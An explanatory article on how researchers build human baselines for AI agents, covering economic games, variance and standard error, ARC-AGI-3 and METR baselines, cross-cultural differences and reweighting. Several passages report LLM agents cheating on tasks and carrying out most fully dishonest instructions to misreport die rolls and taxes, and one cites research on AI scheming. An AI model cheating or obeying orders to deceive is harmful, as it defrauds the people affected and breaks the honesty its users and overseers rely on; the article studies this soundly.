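# Human baselines for AI agent behaviour: choosing the people, matching the conditions and deciding how similar is similar enough

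## Why AI agents are compared with people, and the terms of the comparison

An AI agent is a program in which a model, now usually a large language model (LLM), chooses actions, such as making a move in a game, reporting a figure or spending a budget. To describe how an agent behaves, researchers often give it a task that people have already done and compare the two records. A human baseline is the recorded behaviour of a stated group of people in a task. The people who supplied it are the comparison group, and the people the researcher wants to make a claim about are the target population. The two groups can differ. For example, a researcher may have the choices of 200 students but want to make a claim about adults in general. An agent run is one complete play of the task by the agent.

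An agent's result is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, on this point. Many studies in that field report that a model sometimes falls short of perfect behaviour. They argue that perfection is a poor standard because odd inputs and randomness cause lapses without any ill intent. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers wrote down the most impressive signs their animals made but never estimated how many would occur by chance. The excitement collapsed after Herb Terrace recorded every session with the chimpanzee Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting him. A human baseline is one possible comparison among several, including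 chance, a control condition and an older model, and it suits some purposes better than others.

Researchers compare AI agents with people mostly for two purposes, which Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) call direct interaction and proxy use in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. In direct interaction, agents advise, serve or negotiate with people. In proxy use, researchers study agents in place of people because agents are cheap and quick. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that likeness matters even in direct interaction, because people can more easily predict, and so work with, a partner that reasons roughly as they do.

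### Three questions in one

Comparing an AI agent with people can mean asking whether it performs as well as they do, whether it behaves like them, or whether its conduct is acceptable by human standards.

Comparing the performance of agents and people requires a score on which higher is better, such as games won or money earned. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, covers this kind of comparison. Under the standard, a developer who cites a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and their working conditions.

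An agent meant to resemble people can fail by being too generous or too mean, or by being too steady or too erratic. Ying and colleagues therefore reserve "human-level" for matching or beating people's accuracy, and "human-like" for sharing their errors, their uncertainty and the spread of their answers. Comparisons of conduct also involve norms, and because people break norms too, what they do can differ from what they approve of.

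Performance and likeness to people are separate questions, as a rock-paper-scissors study shows. Wang and colleagues used existing data from 411 people who had played 300-round games against computer opponents. They had several LLMs play the same 15 opponents under the same scoring, with instructions based on the ones the people had read. Every opponent followed a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. When the pattern did not adapt to the player, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 found it sooner than the people did and won more often.

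The LLMs did not play like people. Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict a player's next move from the game so far. The program that best described people predicted the LLMs' moves less well than programs built for the LLMs, and the LLMs' programs did worse on people. The program for people counts how often the opponent plays each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts how often each move follows each other move. These programs are hypotheses about play and don't prove what goes on inside either kind of player, but they suggest that these LLMs would be poor stand-ins for people in research.

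An AI can pass a test of human likeness and still behave differently from the average person. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT play classic economic games and compared them with records of 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students. Their test draws one choice from the chatbot and one from the human pool, and the choice that is more common among people wins. Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won or tied more often than a randomly drawn person would. Yet when dividing $100 with another player, it kept $50 every time, less than the roughly $74 that people kept on average.

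Both halves of that verdict need qualifying. GPT-4 did better than the people if "performing well" means raising the partner's earnings. The test also rewards typical choices, so an agent that always made the most common human choice would never lose, even though no real population behaves that way. GPT-4 is now outdated, but the logic of the case is still useful.

An experiment on cheating by proxy is the clearest case of comparing conduct. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report die rolls for them. Each roll paid one cent per point reported, so an instruction to report only sixes was an instruction to cheat. Another 975 people played the agents and earned more if they complied, and LLMs received the same kind of instructions. A second experiment replaced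 the die with a tax declaration. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions. The LLMs carried out about 60% in the tax task and about 95% in the die task. The LLMs did better than the people if the measure is obedience, but they failed to meet the standard of honesty that many of the people kept even though it reduced their earnings.

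An agent that copied these people exactly would still cheat on at least one in four such orders, and people could find that unacceptable. Researchers can ask people directly what behaviour they find acceptable. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports ratings of appropriateness for two economic games. In the dictator game, people rated the same division most appropriate whether a person or an LLM made it, but an LLM's involvement shifted the ratings of some other divisions.

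The models that Köbis and colleagues tested are also old. *CheatBench* (2026) reports overall cheating rates for newer agents, from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. These rates allow agents to be compared with one another, but judging whether 11.2% is high requires a separate standard. One possible standard is how often people cheat when given the same tasks.

### The games

Much of this work relies on a few games from experimental economics. Their rules are short, the choices are easy to count, and there are large datasets of how people play them. The versions below are those of Mei and colleagues; the sums of money differ between studies.

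| Game | Who moves | What the choices pay | What researchers read from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum; the other has no say | The divider keeps whatever he does not give | Altruism |
| Ultimatum | A proposer offers a split; a responder accepts or rejects it | Acceptance pays out the split; rejection leaves both with nothing | Fairness, spite |
| Trust | An investor passes on part of a sum; a banker sends part of what arrives back | The amount passed on triples on the way | Trust in the investor; fairness, altruism and reciprocity in the banker |
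| Public goods | Each of four players contributes any part of $20 | Each keeps the rest and receives half of the total contributed | Cooperation, altruism, free-riding |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Two players choose at the same time, in each of five rounds, to cooperate or defect | Joint earnings are highest if both cooperate; a lone defector earns more than his partner | Cooperation, reciprocity, strategic reasoning |

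In a public goods game with four players, each might start with 20 tokens and choose how many to contribute. Every token contributed pays half a token to each player, so the group receives two tokens but the contributor gets back only half of one. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 tokens. If everybody contributes everything, each ends with 40. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, each receives 30 from the pot of 60, and the fourth ends with 50 because he also kept his original 20. A player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, but the whole group is poorer if everyone does this than if everyone contributes.

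The prisoner's dilemma has the same tension with two players. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In any single round, a player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition complicates this because a player can punish a defection in the next round. In the data of Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 opened with cooperation in 91.7% of sessions and people in 45.1%, but in every session where GPT-4 had cooperated, it switched to defection after its partner defected. A single percentage cannot show that pattern, so a comparison needs the course of play, which is the full sequence of a player's moves and the situations in which the player made them.

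In several of these games, the obvious best choice for a purely selfish player is to give nothing as dictator, return nothing as banker, or contribute nothing in the public goods game. Many people in Mei and colleagues' records did this, but the chatbots never did. Researchers interpret the distance from the selfish choice as a trait such as altruism, but someone who contributes all 20 tokens may instead expect others to do the same, or may have misread the rules. An LLM may also have seen the test and its expected answers in its training text, a concern that Ying and colleagues raise about well-known psychological tests.

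Human cooperation rates also vary between sources for the same type of game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an average human rate of 28.5%, compared with the 45.1% above, in a repeated game with shuffled opponents, where several small open models exceeded 80%. For the one-shot game, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a survey that took some of its figures from web searches, lists 37% for people and 65% for GPT-3.5. An agent that cooperated 40% of the time would be less cooperative than the first of these three human groups but more cooperative than the other two.

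### An invented study, and the statistics it needs

In a hypothetical study, 24 people each play the public goods game once, and one agent plays it 500 times. The game follows the rules just given, with 20 tokens.

| | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Give 0 tokens | 30% | 0% |
| Give 10 tokens | 40% | 90% |
| Give 20 tokens | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | 10 | 11 |
| Standard deviation | 7.75 | 3 |
| Number observed | 24 people | 500 runs |

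(Twenty-four people cannot split exactly 30/40/30. The nearest they could come is 7, 10 and 7. The round shares keep the sums easy.)

The first three rows show the distribution, which is the share of plays in which each possible choice occurred. The mean, or average choice, can mislead because very different distributions can have the same mean. If all 24 people gave 10, their mean would still be 10.

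The standard deviation describes how far choices typically lie from the mean. To get it, take each choice's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the square root. For the people, 30% lie 10 below the mean, 40% lie on it and 30% lie 10 above:

√(0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 100) = √60 ≈ 7.75

For the agent, 90% of runs lie 1 below the mean of 11 and 10% lie 9 above it:

√(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81) = √9 = 3

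The standard error, which is easily confused with the standard deviation, measures how far a sample's mean is likely to be from the population mean. Another 24 people from the same population might average 9 or 11.5 tokens instead of 10. For independent observations, the estimated standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. That gives 7.75/√24 ≈ 1.58 tokens for the people and 3/√500 ≈ 0.13 for the agent. Testing four times as many people would halve the first figure, but more agent runs would not change it because they provide no information about people.

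The agent's 500 runs are repeated draws from one system, so they are closer to one person asked 500 times than to 500 participants. Mei and colleagues note that in their own data the chatbot's variation is within one subject while the human variation is across subjects, so a difference between the two spreads means little by itself.

The 24 people in the invented study played once each, so their results don't show how much any one person's choices vary. Two quite different populations could have produced their row of the table. In the first, each person always makes the same choice, with three in ten giving nothing, four in ten giving 10 and three in ten giving all 20. In the second, everyone has a 30% chance of giving nothing, a 40% chance of giving 10 and a 30% chance of giving 20 each time they play. The standard deviation of one person's choices is zero in the first population and 7.75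 in the second. The agent's is 3, so it is more variable than anyone in the first population and much less variable than anyone in the second. People would have to play more than once for us to tell which population they came from.

People who disagree can each be quite sure of their own answer, even though their pooled answers look like deep uncertainty. Ying and colleagues give the example of the photograph of a dress whose colours people saw differently.

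LLM agents can differ far more between models than between runs of the same model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured cheating by seven models working beside a peer that was silent, honest or deviant, with 60 agents per model in each condition. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 100%, whatever the peer did. (GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the peer's messages, so its results don't show how it would respond to them.) Since neither model's agents varied at all, a researcher who tested only one of the two would have had no sign that the other behaved differently. The pooled rate with a silent peer, 62.9%, is not close to the rate of any of the seven models. The 500 runs of the invented agent likewise give a very precise description of one model under one set of instructions, but they don't show what another model would do.

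Whether that agent plays like those people depends on how they are compared. Their means are only one token apart on a scale of 20, but three in ten people give nothing, which the agent never does. To decide whether they are similar, we need a way to measure the distance between two sets of choices and a limit on how much distance still counts as similar. We then need an equivalence test to see whether 24 people are enough to rule out a distance above that limit.

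## Choosing which people to compare with

Which people to compare an agent with depends on the claim being tested, so the claim has to specify a population. "The agent cooperates about as much as people do" is too vague to guide recruitment. If the claim is instead that the agent gives about as much in a one-shot public goods game as adults who have never played it, the researcher can look for a comparison group that resembles those adults. If the group still differs from them, weighting the answers by age or country can correct for some of the differences, but not for traits that nobody recorded.

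Different claims can call for different people even when the agent and the task stay the same. For tests of chemical and biological capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* favours experts as the comparison group, because evaluators often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence. But one of the main worries behind these tests is that a model will let a novice do an expert's work, and a comparison with experts gives only indirect evidence about that.

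### Novices, regular players and experts

People who play the same game can differ enormously in skill, which is why Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, call "human-like" an ambiguous goal. They cite research on the shooter game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, which found that skill distinguished patterns of play more than any other factor. Less skilled players who faced experts were outliers in a statistical analysis of the play. A test of human likeness based only on expert play could therefore reject real people.

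Experience with the particular game matters too. A novice is new to this kind of game, while a first-time player has never seen this one but may know many similar games. Suppose the 24 people in the invented study were first-time players, and the researcher also tests 24 regular players. Of the regulars, 60% give nothing, 30% give 10 tokens and 10% give 20, so their mean is 5. The agent's mean is 11, which is one token above the first-time players' mean and six above the regulars'. A researcher who allows a gap of two tokens would call the agent similar to first-time players and different from regulars.

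Chess makes skill easy to specify because players have ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Each of the original Maia chess models was trained on games between players in one narrow rating band, to predict the move such players make even when a stronger one exists. A researcher can then claim that a model plays like people rated around 1500, and test this on new games by people with that rating. The claim doesn't extend to beginners or grandmasters. Most tasks in this field have no ratings, so researchers have to ask participants how much experience they have and report the answers.

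Experts also differ from one another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes sample text about an imaginary panel of 15 experts who average 62% on a test. The microbiologists on the panel average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens, but 58.3% on questions about delivery. A model that scored 65% on every topic would beat the panel's average but score below the microbiologists on their own subject.

### Recruiting and screening

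The recruitment method determines who could have taken part. In snowball recruitment, early participants bring in people they know, which helps when experts are scarce. But colleagues often share training and habits, so 15 people found this way can reveal less about a profession than 15 chosen independently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says developers should disclose any aspect of recruitment likely to bias the group, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. Its sample text describes a hypothetical panel of 15 people, recruited partly through referrals, 13 of whom were based in the United States.

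Researchers then usually exclude some of the people they recruited. In the invented comparison group of 24 people, 7 gave nothing, 10 gave 10 tokens and 7 gave 20. Suppose a quiz on the rules removes four people who gave all 20 tokens because they thought they would personally get double back. The remaining 20 people average 8 tokens. If the researcher instead uses a speed check, and it removes four people who gave nothing and clicked through too fast to have read the rules, the remaining 20 average 12. The agent averages 11, so it looks more generous than the people left after the quiz but less generous than those left after the speed check. Both checks are reasonable, so the researcher should choose between them before seeing anyone's contribution.

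### Turning the group into one number: ARC-AGI-3

After choosing the group, the researcher has to decide which summary of it to use as the baseline. In the invented study, the median (the middle choice) is 10 tokens for both the people and the agent, so comparing medians shows no difference, although the means differ by one token. If the baseline is the best player, defined as the one who earns the most, it is zero tokens given, and the agent's mean is 11 tokens above it. For a claim about likeness, the whole distribution is usually the safest baseline because the researcher can compute all the others from it. A claim about performance often needs a single number, and the result can depend on which number the researcher chooses.

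ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games whose rules and goal players must discover without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, which built the games, tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for any special skill. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 458.) Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants had one attempt at each game. They were paid a fixed fee and a small bonus per game solved. About ten people tried each game. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, and it did not count a session of 30 actions or fewer as an attempt.

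The participants are first-time players, which suits the foundation's aim of measuring how efficiently people learn something new. But they include only people who could come to one building in one city.

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark in March with the claim that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The 100% follows from how the foundation selected the games, and does not mean that a typical participant finished every one. The foundation tested people on 414 candidate games and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people had solved all of it. ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Across these games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried sp80 did.

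The human score on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, could be misread in the same way. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 100% human score meant that at least two people had solved at least part of each task. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

To set the baseline for a level of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation ranks everyone who completed that level by the number of actions they took and picks the person in the middle. With five finishers this is the third. With four it is also the third, because the foundation takes the slower of the middle two, which it calls the upper median. The agent's score on the level is then

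(baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper from November, still uses this baseline.

The original baseline was stricter. The Decoder reported at launch that it was the second-best of ten first-time players, with the best excluded as an outlier. ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The foundation also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%.

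ARC Prize changed the baseline because one set by the second-best player partly measured luck. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach however well the person played afterwards. ARC Prize changed the cap because someone could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%, since their results on the other levels could not make up for the bad one.

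An invented example shows how much the baseline can matter. Ten people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 34, 40, 44, 50, 60, 80 and 120 actions, and an agent finishes it in 44.

| Baseline | Actions | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 20 | 21% |
| Second-best player (rule at launch) | 24 | 30% |
| Upper median (rule since April 2026) | 44 | 100% |
| Mean | 50.2 | Over 100% |

The same play by the agent scores far below human level under the launch rule and exactly at human level under the current one. But the revision raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. One likely reason the models of that spring gained so little is that they finished few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline. The revision also makes no difference on levels that very few people finished. On the last level of sp80, which two people finished, the second-best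 player is also the upper median. On a level with ten finishers, the baseline moves from the second-best player to the sixth.

The median finisher is also a stronger player than the median participant, because people who got stuck drop out of the ranking. For example, sp80 has six levels, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on, which adds up to 21. A player's score can be at most the weighted share of levels completed. The middle participants completed two levels, so they could score at most 3/21, or 14%. An agent that completed three levels at exactly the baseline number of actions would get 6/21, or 29%. It would have got further than seven of the twelve people, even though its score looks poor beside a human score of "100%".

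A forum user, momom2, notes that the baseline may be close to the smallest possible number of actions in some games and far above it in others. Two agents with the same score on different games may then differ greatly in how close they came to the best possible play.

### Professionals and their failed attempts: METR

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of its tasks by how long skilled professionals take to complete them. It proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. If the human times change, the horizon changes too, even if the agent's performance stays the same.

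METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people in its human baseline as paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know the field but not the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. If such people took a quarter of the time on every task, an agent with a four-hour horizon would have a one-hour horizon when measured against them.

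METR sets the length of most tasks at the geometric mean of the successful attempts. To find the geometric mean of two times, multiply them and take the square root; for three times, take the cube root. This reduces the influence of one very slow person. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and a third gives up after 10. METR's rule gives

√(2 × 8) = 4 hours

If the researcher instead counted the third person as finishing at 10 hours, the result would be

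∛(2 × 8 × 10) ≈ 5.4 hours

and even that is too low if he would have needed longer. Leaving out failures can therefore make hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so make the agent's horizon look shorter too. But people also give up out of boredom or because the pay isn't worth it. Counting those failures would make a task look harder than it is.

According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives little weight to its human participants' success rates because the participants had weak incentives to complete long tasks. The post argues for using these rates anyway, by defining a model's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to that of people. A model would then no longer have to reach a fixed 50% success rate on tasks that many people fail.

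This measure is extremely sensitive to which people are chosen. In a discussion of another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, its author considers what would happen if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would then be 35.9 minutes. The author's estimate of when models would reach human level changed much less, from early 2026 to late 2026, so a trend can still be useful when a poor baseline makes any single comparison almost worthless.

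Human data are scarcest for long tasks. METR (2026) reported that its suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but that it had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. The previous version had measured times for 6 of 14 such tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%. Expert estimates may be accurate, but they aren't observations of how long people took. The lack of measured times matters most for the strongest models, because only long tasks can still distinguish them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

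### Authors as players and reused data

Some comparison groups are weak because the researchers used whoever was available. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the rules of a strategy game until its two sides, Empire and Nomads, win about equally often. LLM agents play the test games, and the researchers wanted to know whether the resulting rules would also be fair for people. The human players were four of the paper's own authors, all graduate students who had played turn-based strategy games before. They played 60 games against one another, and Empire won 32.

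Three of the authors then played 40 games each against the agents, without knowing whether they were facing the smaller or the larger of two models. They won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger, which the researchers describe as a substantial gap in skill.

That gap may not hold for other people. Authors are likely to know their own game better than a newcomer would, and they also know which results would help the paper. Experience seems to have mattered even among these three, since most of the agents' wins came in an author's first games, before he had paid attention to the scoring rules. The agents might have won many more games if 120 first-time players had played one each. The researchers disclose who played and call their evidence preliminary. Their design supports a narrower claim, that three experienced players could usually beat these agents.

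Reusing published data can supply far more people at little cost, but the researcher has to accept someone else's choices about recruitment and screening. With data such as the records Mei and colleagues used, which came mostly from students, the researcher has to start with the available people and work out what claim they can support. The 342 published ARC-AGI-3 plays need the same care because they cover only the public games. The 42% completion rate would probably be too high a standard for an agent playing the harder private games.

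### What a developer should report

Readers need to know about these choices to judge them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets two levels of detail for a developer's report, a minimum and a higher level that earns full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
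| Results | Suitable summary figures, such as the mean | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing those figures, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems such as poor effort |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details supporting the reason, why the other comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

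Developers who reuse another team's data on people still have to include the details in their own report. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it with a poor comparison group. *RuleSmith* reports the number of players, their background and the fact that they were authors, which is most of what the "people" row requires.

In safety testing, people who don't try hard produce a low baseline, which may make a model look more dangerous than it is.

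A developer may have good reason to leave out a human baseline if the test is illegal or unsafe for people to take, or if earlier models have already scored far above experts. A panel of specialists can instead agree in advance on the scores that would cause concern. The developer can also compare the model with a stronger one, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a ratchet effect, in which each new model can look unremarkable next to the last one while capability keeps rising.

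### Participants who answer with AI tools

A participant who secretly asks a chatbot what to do adds the chatbot's choice to the human baseline, so an agent could pass as human-like partly because some participants used AI. Suppose six of the 24 people in the invented study do this. Three would have given nothing and three would have given all 20 tokens, but the chatbot advises each of them to give 10. The number of people giving 0, 10 and 20 tokens changes from 7, 10 and 7 to 4, 16 and 4. The mean stays at 10, so checking it would not reveal the problem. However, the share who give 10 tokens rises from 42% to 67%, much closer to the agent's 90%, and the standard deviation falls from about 7.6 to 5.8.

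On a performance test, the error can go in the opposite direction, because a tool that is good at the task raises the human score and makes the agent under test look weaker.

A ban on AI tools is hard to enforce when people work from home. In the sample text of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, imaginary experts have up to eight hours for a remote test and may use the internet but not AI assistants. The text mentions no check on whether they complied. Supervision made outside help harder to get in the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, but only people who could travel to the test centre could take part. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a broader group and better evidence that the answers are human.

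Removing people afterwards because their choices look like a chatbot's can introduce a new bias, since some of them will have made those choices themselves. In the contaminated group above, 16 people gave 10 tokens, and ten of them did so without help. Removing all 16 would leave only people who gave nothing or everything, and the agent would look less human than it is. Evidence that doesn't depend on the choice, such as a log of text pasted into the answer form, is safer, although it would miss someone who consults a chatbot on a phone. If doubt remains, the researcher can run the comparison with and without the suspected participants. If the verdict changes, he needs better data before claiming either result.

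## When the people differ in age, country or background

Groups of people can play the same game so differently that an agent looks generous compared with one group and selfish compared with another. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence. Twelve field researchers ran economic games in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, slash-and-burn farmers and nomadic herders, across twelve countries. In every society, pairs of anonymous players played the ultimatum game once, for stakes worth at least a day's local wage.

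Across the 564 pairs, the average offer ranged from 26% of the sum in one society to 58% in another. In industrialized countries, the average is typically between 40% and 50%. Responders' decisions also varied. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although almost half were for 30% or less. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 24% of offers. In Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half.

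Some of this variation could come from how the researchers ran the games. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village, players divided cigarettes instead of money, which would have looked like gambling. But large differences remained when the same researcher used the same procedure. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average, the Mapuche of Chile 34% and students at the University of California, Los Angeles, 48%. The averages for single societies are rough, since only 21 Machiguenga pairs and 10 Kazakh pairs took part.

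People in six of the societies or neighbouring groups also played a public goods game, as did students at the University of Michigan. The table shows each group's average contribution, rescaled to the 20 tokens used in the invented study.

| Group | People | Mean contribution | Out of 20 tokens | Gave nothing | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 21 | 22% | 4.4 | 38% | 0% |
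| Mapuche | 12 | 34% | 6.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Michigan students | 64 | 43% | 8.6 | 33% | 26% |
| Tsimane | 134 | 54% | 10.8 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Huinca (non-Mapuche Chileans) | 12 | 58% | 11.6 | 0% | 17% |
| Orma | 24 | 58% | 11.6 | 0% | 25% |
| Aché | 64 | 65% | 13.0 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The invented agent gives 11 tokens on average, more than the Michigan students and less than the Aché. It usually gives half and never gives nothing. More than half of the students gave either nothing or everything, but hardly any of the Tsimane or Aché did. A researcher who had tested only students might therefore call the agent's steady, middling gifts a sign of a machine, when people elsewhere play in much the same way. (The rules differed somewhat between sites. The Tsimane and Orma games had the same group size and return as the invented one, while the Machiguenga and the students took tokens out of a shared pool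 instead of paying them in.)

Henrich and colleagues found that a person's society explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers in the ultimatum game, so a national or tribal average is a poor guide to what any one person will offer. After they controlled for society, a proposer's age, sex, education and relative wealth did not predict the offer. The differences between societies correlated with how much people bought and sold in markets and how much their living depended on cooperating with people outside the family. A researcher who balances a sample by age and sex could miss differences in market trade and cooperation.

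### The usual participants

In earlier experiments, university students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta all played the ultimatum game in much the same way. This suggested that country hardly mattered, but the experiments had compared only students.

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for populations that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja note in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) that these populations make up about 13% of the world's people but dominate behavioural research. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites counts that show a similar imbalance in computing research: 73% of papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and 84% at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, focused on Western populations.

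Comparisons between agents and people share this skew, even when they don't use student-heavy records such as those of Mei and colleagues. The ratings of appropriate conduct in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* come entirely from Western, highly developed countries. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who had played a ten-round public goods game. The people's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed level or rose. Many other studies have found the same decline in people, so this contrast probably holds outside St. Gallen. The size of the gap in any one round is harder to generalize, because human contributions vary so much from place to place.

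### Which countries' people the models resemble

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) examined which people OpenAI's GPT most resembles. It compared GPT's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes, with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers tended to be less like a nation's average answers the further that nation was culturally from the United States. The correlation between resemblance and cultural distance was −0.70 across the 49 nations for which an existing measure of distance was available. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. In some respects, they differed from the answers of every nation.

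Newer models still lean towards some groups. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Their score for one person and one question is

1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

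If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. On the questions that all the models answered, their average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. People who were richer, more educated or from more Western countries tended to get higher scores. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in scores as fifteen social and demographic traits together, and country and traits combined explained considerably more than either alone. Describing a comparison group only as "Poles" or only as "graduates" therefore leaves out information that helps explain the scores.

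A model's exact place among the world's cultures is much less certain than its general Western lean. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place twelve models, many of them small, on a cultural map built from ten survey questions in 88 countries. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all fell in the half of the map that stands for self-expression, which fits the lean found earlier. But changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries lie from each other. In 49 of 117 cases, the noise in a model's answers from repeated sampling and rewording was larger than the spread between models.

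All these results concern stated attitudes, and a model that shares Swedish opinions about trust might still not play the trust game as Swedes do. When González Bonorino and colleagues had ChatGPT play the dictator and ultimatum games without cultural instructions, it was consistently generous, somewhat more so than WEIRD people typically are. Its survey answers would have poorly predicted which people it resembled in the games.

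### An agent has no age or nationality

Researchers who compare two groups of people can match them, for example by pairing each 30-year-old woman in the first group with a 30-year-old woman in the second. They can't match people to an LLM agent this way because it has no age, sex, income or nationality.

The developer's country is a poor substitute. On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, OpenAI's GPT-4o lies less than one unit from the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B but about three units from GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model.

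*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) raises the possibility of treating each of an LLM's answers as a random draw from the human population, rather than as another answer from one subject. A population has an age distribution that researchers could match, but they would still have to choose the population, and nothing in the agent determines which one to choose.

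The researcher can name a target population and make the human sample represent it. For an agent that will negotiate with small-scale farmers in Kenya, the relevant people are those farmers, whatever country the model comes from. If some groups are underrepresented in the sample, the researcher can recruit more people from those groups or give more weight to the ones already included.

### Reweighting the people

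Suppose 100 people play the public goods game of the invented study, and 80 of them are students. The students give 8 tokens on average and the others give 13. The researcher wants to make a claim about a population that is only 10% students.

The plain average of the sample is

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 13 = 9.0 tokens

Researchers can reweight the sample by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the sample.

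| | Students | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 80 | 20 |
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target population | 10% | 90% |
| Weight per person | 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125 | 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5 |
| People × weight | 10 | 90 |
| Mean gift | 8 | 13 |

The 80 students now count as 10 people and the 20 others as 90. The weighted average is

(10 × 8 + 90 × 13) ÷ 100 = 12.5 tokens

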